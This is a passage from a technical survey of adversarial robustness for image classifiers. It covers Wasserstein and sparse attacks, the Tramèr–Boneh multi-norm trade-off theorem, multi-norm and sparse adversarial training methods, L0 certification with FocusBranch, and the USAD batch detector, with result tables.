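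Wong and colleagues reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3% with perturbations within a Wasserstein distance of 0.1, equivalent to moving a tenth of the image's brightness by one pixel. Adversarial training raised accuracy under this attack to 76%. But the allowed perturbations must keep total brightness the same, which excludes an attack that merely lightens a few pixels. Projecting a perturbed image back into the allowed set is also difficult. Wu, Wang and Yu (2020), in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks*, found that at a distance of 0.005 an attack using the earlier approximate projection left a network at 65.6% accuracy, while their own attack left it at 3.4%, so the 76% is probably too high.

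### Projected Displacement

Projected Displacement makes the size of a perturbation depend on its direction and on the image. Muthukumar and colleagues call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the true label. They find such directions in the training data, since the straight line from an image x to any image x̃ with a different label must eventually reach that other label. If u is this direction as a unit vector, the threat of a perturbation δ is

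threat(x, δ) = max over u of max(u·δ, 0) / (½‖x̃ − x‖₂).

The threat is zero if δ points away from every image with another label, and it reaches 1 when δ leads halfway to one of them.

In the four-coordinate example, let x = (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.99), and let the only image with another label be x̃ = (0.80, 0.50, 0.70, 0.19). The difference x̃ − x has length 1, so u = (0.6, 0, 0, −0.8). The perturbation (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) has a threat of 0.18/0.5 = 0.36. Its reverse, (−0.3, 0, 0.4, 0), has a threat of 0, and (0.3, 0, 0, −0.4), which leads halfway to x̃, has a threat of 1. All three perturbations have the same L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity sizes.

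For ImageNet, the method uses 50 images of each other label, which gives 49,950 directions per image. Each direction limits δ to one side of a flat surface, so the allowed set is convex and an attack can project onto it. Muthukumar and colleagues tested the measure on 150 common corruptions, such as blur, noise and snow at five severities. A single limit on the threat could admit most of the corruptions while excluding changes from one class to another, which an L-infinity limit could not do. DreamSim, a learned distance tuned on human judgements, also separated the two kinds of change, but it needs a large pretrained network.

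The sampled directions only roughly approximate the true class boundaries. A perturbation perpendicular to every sampled direction has a threat of zero, however large it is. A harmless perturbation can also have a fairly high threat. On the rose hip image, harmless motion blur had a threat of 1.30, compared with 0.82 for noise, 0.38 for stronger colours and 3.16 for the label-changing perturbation.

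The robustness scores are less convincing than the separation of corruptions. Muthukumar and colleagues ran AutoAttack on six ImageNet networks at an L-infinity budget of 16/255, then projected the finished perturbations onto the new set. Accuracy rose for every network, from 4% to 17% for a large XCiT transformer. Some of this rise may reflect a weaker attack. Shirian and colleagues found that trimming a finished L1 perturbation produces a far weaker attack than applying the limit during the search, and Muthukumar and colleagues acknowledge that an adapted attack would often give lower accuracy.

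### The trade-off theorem

Any of these sets makes a harder test. Resisting several shapes at once is a separate difficulty, and Tramèr and Boneh prove that it is impossible for some data. In their setting, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong coordinate, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. Each of d weak coordinates is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α. The sum of the weak coordinates is informative about y, even though each one alone carries almost no information.

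Take d = 3,072, α = 2 and p₀ = 0.95, which makes η about 0.036. A classifier that reads only x₀ is right 95% of the time, and one that adds up the weak coordinates is right 97.7% of the time. Their weaknesses are opposite:

- An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.072, can't reverse x₀. But shifting every weak coordinate by 2η moves its average from ηy to −ηy, and the accuracy of the second classifier drops to 2.3%.
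- An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn x₀ from 1 to −1, which reduces the accuracy of the first classifier to zero. The same budget changes the sum of the weak coordinates by at most 2, when the sum is typically around 111, so the second classifier is still right 97.5% of the time.

The theorem shows that no classifier can do well against both attacks. The average of its error rates under the two is at least one half, which is no better than always returning the same label. Suppose the L-infinity attacker shifts the weak coordinates of an input labelled +1 so that they are centred on −η. The strong feature x₀ is still +1 with probability p₀. Now suppose the L1 attacker reverses x₀ in an input labelled −1. The weak coordinates are already centred on −η, and x₀ is now +1 with probability p₀. The two results have the same distribution, so the classifier can't tell them apart. If it answers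 +1 with probability r, it is wrong with probability 1 − r in the first case and r in the second, and these add up to 1. The sum is the same when the labels are swapped.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for L-infinity changes combined with small rotations and shifts. The rotations and shifts can move the strong coordinate to one of N positions among the weak ones. The average error is at least one half minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49.

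The proof depends on budgets just large enough to reverse each kind of evidence. Tramèr and Boneh show that with other budgets, a classifier can be robust to both attacks on the same kind of data, but only if it is non-linear. They also say that these distributions are much simpler than real data, and that the result does not necessarily mean adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They hypothesize that networks learn superficial patterns with similar properties.

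### How large the trade-off is in practice

To measure the trade-off on real images, Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks on two types of attack at once. They paired L-infinity perturbations of up to 4/255 with either L1 perturbations of up to about 7.8 or rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. The L-infinity and L1 budgets were both smaller than usual. One training method computes both perturbations for each image and trains on the one with the higher loss, while the other trains on both.

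| Training | Accuracy, L-infinity or L1 | Accuracy, L-infinity or rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other attack only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both perturbations | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| The worse perturbation | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Best possible without a trade-off | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The last row shows the accuracy of the specialised network on the harder of the two attacks. A single network trained on both attacks can't be expected to beat that accuracy. The best ones fell about five percentage points short, which is a real loss but far smaller than the theorem's worst case. These networks classified every training image correctly, so the shortfall appears only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorised more because they found no features robust to both attacks.

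Results were much worse on handwritten digits, where the network trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks had an accuracy of only 52%. Its gradients were masked, and Tramèr and Boneh traced the masking to the first layer. Many units there don't respond to brightness below 0.3, the L-infinity budget. Most pixels of a digit are black, so an L-infinity attacker can't activate these units. An L1 or L2 attacker can raise a black pixel above 0.3, but the gradient is zero until the pixel crosses that threshold, so PGD has no gradient to follow. The training attacks failed for the same reason, which made the network appear to be learning robustness.

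### Training against several norms cheaply

Running three attacks for every training image nearly triples the computation needed for adversarial training. Maini, Wong and Kolter reduced this in 2020 with multi steepest descent (MSD), which runs a single attack. At each iteration, it computes the gradient once, tries an L1, an L2 and an L-infinity step, and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

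Croce and Hein go further and drop the L2 attack. Their method, extreme norms adversarial training (E-AT), relies on the convex-hull argument that L1 and L-infinity robustness together imply L2 robustness at the usual budget if the network behaves linearly. For each batch of images, E-AT runs either the L1 or the L-infinity attack, with probabilities proportional to the network's current error rates under them. If the error rates are 60% under L1 and 40% under L-infinity, the L1 attack has a 60% chance of being used.

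They compared the methods by fine-tuning an L-infinity-trained ResNet-18 for three passes through the CIFAR-10 training data.

| Method | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 151 |
| One random norm per batch | 83.5% | 43.5% | 68.0% | 47.4% | 41.0% | 161 |
| Average of three attacks | 84.2% | 43.3% | 68.4% | 46.9% | 40.6% | 479 |
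| Worst of three attacks | 82.2% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 |
| MSD | 82.2% | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 306 |
| E-AT | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 |

The methods differ a lot in training time but hardly at all in union accuracy, where the gap between MSD and E-AT is smaller than the variation between E-AT runs. Three passes of E-AT take eight minutes and raise union accuracy from 7.7% to 42.2%, but lower L-infinity accuracy by four points. When trained from scratch, MSD did slightly better than E-AT, at 43.9% compared with 42.4%.

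E-AT never trains on L2 attacks, but its L2 accuracy is as good as that of methods that do. Croce and Hein tested the linear argument further by varying the two budgets while holding their product constant, so that the predicted L2 robustness stayed at about 0.62. The networks resisted L2 attacks about equally well for every pair of budgets, although the guarantee for arbitrary classifiers ranged from 0.13 to 0.44.

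Fine-tuning also works on large networks. It raised a WideResNet-70-16's union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%, but lowered its L-infinity accuracy from 65.6% to 54.3%, so networks fine-tuned this way rank lower on a leaderboard that uses only L-infinity accuracy. On ImageNet, one pass raised an XCiT transformer's union accuracy from 2.7% to 26.7%. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) later reached 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet.

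Training on several norms also helps against shapes outside all of those norm balls. The E-AT network withstood all eight unseen attacks on 15.9% of images. That is almost twice the 8.6% of the best network trained on one norm, but at least one attack still succeeded on the other 84%. The E-AT network was about as good as the L1-trained network against scattered pixels and better against frames, snow and JPEG changes.

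### Training against sparse attacks

Multi-norm training usually leaves out the L0 attack, partly because it takes so much compute. Strong sparse attacks take many steps, and adversarial training has to run one for every batch. Training against a single-step attack takes far less compute, but it fails because the single step mostly perturbs the wrong pixels.

Zhong and colleagues argue that an unusually rugged training loss makes this worse. Suppose a small update changes the network's parameters from θ₁ to θ₂, and let δ₁ and δ₂ be the worst perturbations before and after. They prove that the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters can change by up to

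A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + C,

where A, B and C are constants that depend on the network. The first term vanishes as the update gets smaller, but the second may not, because the worst pixels can suddenly be in a different part of the image. Two sparse perturbations can also be much farther apart than two perturbations within the usual L1, L2 or L-infinity budget. Training then has to follow a gradient that jumps.

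The proposed remedy, Fast-LS-l0, smooths the loss in two ways. It replaces the hard label, which gives the correct class a probability of 1, with a softer one based on the network's own predictions. It also trains on a weighted average of the losses on the original and perturbed images, which shrinks the term that depends on the perturbations. Adding random noise to the training images helps further. Soft labels mattered more than averaging. On top of plain one-step training, averaging alone raised accuracy from 0.0% to 2.6%, while one form of soft labels raised it to 29.3%.

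The next table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with times on one graphics processor and accuracy under the Sparse-AutoAttack ensemble at 20 pixels.

| Training | Time | No attack | 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps, plain | 5 h 16 min | 84.5% | 36.2% |
| 20 steps, smoothed | 5 h 30 min | 89.8% | 61.7% |
| 20 steps, smoothed further, with noise | 5 h 22 min | 82.2% | 65.5% |
| One step, Fast-LS-l0 | 50 min | 82.5% | 63.0% |

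The single-step version loses 2.5 points and needs less than a sixth of the time. On ImageNet-100 it took about 44 hours, compared with 325 for plain 20-step training.

The Fast-LS-l0 network also shows fewer signs of gradient masking than the one in the second row, against which random search was far stronger than Sparse-PGD. Random search left Fast-LS-l0 with 65.4% accuracy and Sparse-PGD left it with 67.2%, so attacks with and without gradients were nearly equally strong. But Zhong and colleagues tested it only against sparse attacks. The L0-trained network that Scionis and colleagues tested did badly under every other norm, so sparse training alone may just move the weakness to other norms.

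### Proving robustness to changed pixels

Patch defences can certify large ImageNet networks because a patch fits in relatively few places. Scattered pixels allow far more combinations. There are about 2.4 × 10¹² ways to choose five pixels in a 28 by 28 image, and a proof has to cover all of them, with every possible brightness. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks many of these combinations at once.

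Like other fast verifiers, FocusBranch replaces the network with linear bounds. For each pixel, these bounds limit how much changing it could reduce the correct label's lead over another label. If the largest reductions add up to less than the lead, no allowed perturbation can cause an error. Suppose the lead is 1.0, two pixels may change, and four pixels can reduce the lead by up to 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The two largest add up to 1.3, so this simple proof fails.

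FocusBranch then divides the problem into cases. If at least one of the changed pixels is the third or fourth, the largest possible reduction is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, and one calculation proves that all five such pairs are harmless. The only remaining pair is the first two pixels, which an exact but slow solver can check. In general, each case specifies a group of pixels and the minimum number of them that must change. FocusBranch samples some cases first to estimate which way of dividing the problem will be fastest.

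Deng and colleagues tested 13 small networks. For five of them, the table shows how many images had a proof, out of 100 images for the first three networks and 10 for the last two. Units are neurons.

| Data and network | Units | 3 pixels | 5 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 384 | 89 | 70 | 49 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 3,604 | 84 | 67 | 55 |
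| Clothing, convolutional | 4,504 | 68 | 32 | 4 |
| Handwritten digits, largest network | 34,688 | 8 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4,852 | 4 | – | – |

For five-pixel perturbations, FocusBranch proved robustness for 641 of the 740 correctly classified images with no known attack, compared with 375 for the best earlier verifier. The time limit was 30 minutes per image. On the largest network, successful proofs took 13 minutes on average even for three-pixel perturbations.

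These proofs still cover much smaller cases than the attack tests do. Sparse attacks on CIFAR-10 usually change 20 pixels per image and target much larger networks, while the CIFAR-10 result here concerns three-pixel changes to ten images. For the networks on public leaderboards, accuracy under attack is still the only practical measure of L0 robustness.

### Detecting perturbed inputs at run time

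All the tests so far measure a model before anyone uses it, by estimating how often an attack would succeed. A detector instead checks whether a particular input has been altered. The detector can be useful even if the classifier stays as vulnerable as before, as long as it raises an alarm in time.

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, describe a recent detector that examines batches of images instead of single ones. It compares the incoming batch with a set of clean reference images using two statistics. Both work on the features that the classifier computes just before its final scores:

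- The spread statistic measures whether the features of the batch are more or less scattered than those of the clean images.
- The noise statistic adds random noise to each image many times and measures how the features vary, since adversarial images often lie near a decision boundary and react more strongly.

USAD combines the two into one number. To set the alarm threshold, it pools the batch with the reference images, reshuffles them into two groups many times and computes the number for each split. The alarm goes off if the number for the real split is higher than 95% of those for the random splits. Clean batches from the same source as the reference images therefore trigger a false alarm at most 5% of the time. A harmless change in the source can also trigger the alarm.

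On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, USAD detected every batch of ten PGD images at a budget of 4/255. Real traffic would mix altered images with clean ones, which makes detection harder. USAD flagged 90% of batches of 50 when 40% of the images were adversarial, but only 35% when 20% were. Larger batches help, but according to Zhou and colleagues, halving the adversarial share requires roughly four times as many images. An attacker who needs only one success can hide a single altered image among many clean ones.

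A detector also has to withstand attackers who know about it, so Zhou and colleagues adapted PGD to raise the classifier's loss while keeping the detector's statistic low. The table gives the share of fully adversarial batches detected, and each row uses a separate adapted attack.

| Statistic | Ordinary PGD, 10 images | Adapted PGD, 10 images | Adapted PGD, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 100% | 18.6% | 61.4% |
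| Noise | 48.6% | 38.8% | 91.4% |
| USAD | 100% | 81.8% | 100% |

The combination held up well, but that test used an L-infinity attack with a budget of 4/255. Zhou and colleagues tested sparse attacks using Sparse-PGD with 10 to 100 changed pixels and L1-APGD with budgets of 10 to 30. USAD detected essentially every batch in nearly all these settings. In a separate test of a sparse attack on 65 videos, it detected 81.5% of the altered clips and raised no false alarms.

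The paper doesn't describe adapting the sparse attacks to the detector, so these rates apply to an attacker who is unaware of it or ignores it. The L1 results may be especially fragile. At a budget of 10, the noise statistic detected only 23.1% of batches and the spread statistic 97.7%, so USAD's success against L1 attacks depends mostly on the spread statistic, which the adapted L-infinity attack suppressed most easily. Sparse-PGD and L1-APGD both use gradients, so an attacker could add the same penalty to their loss.
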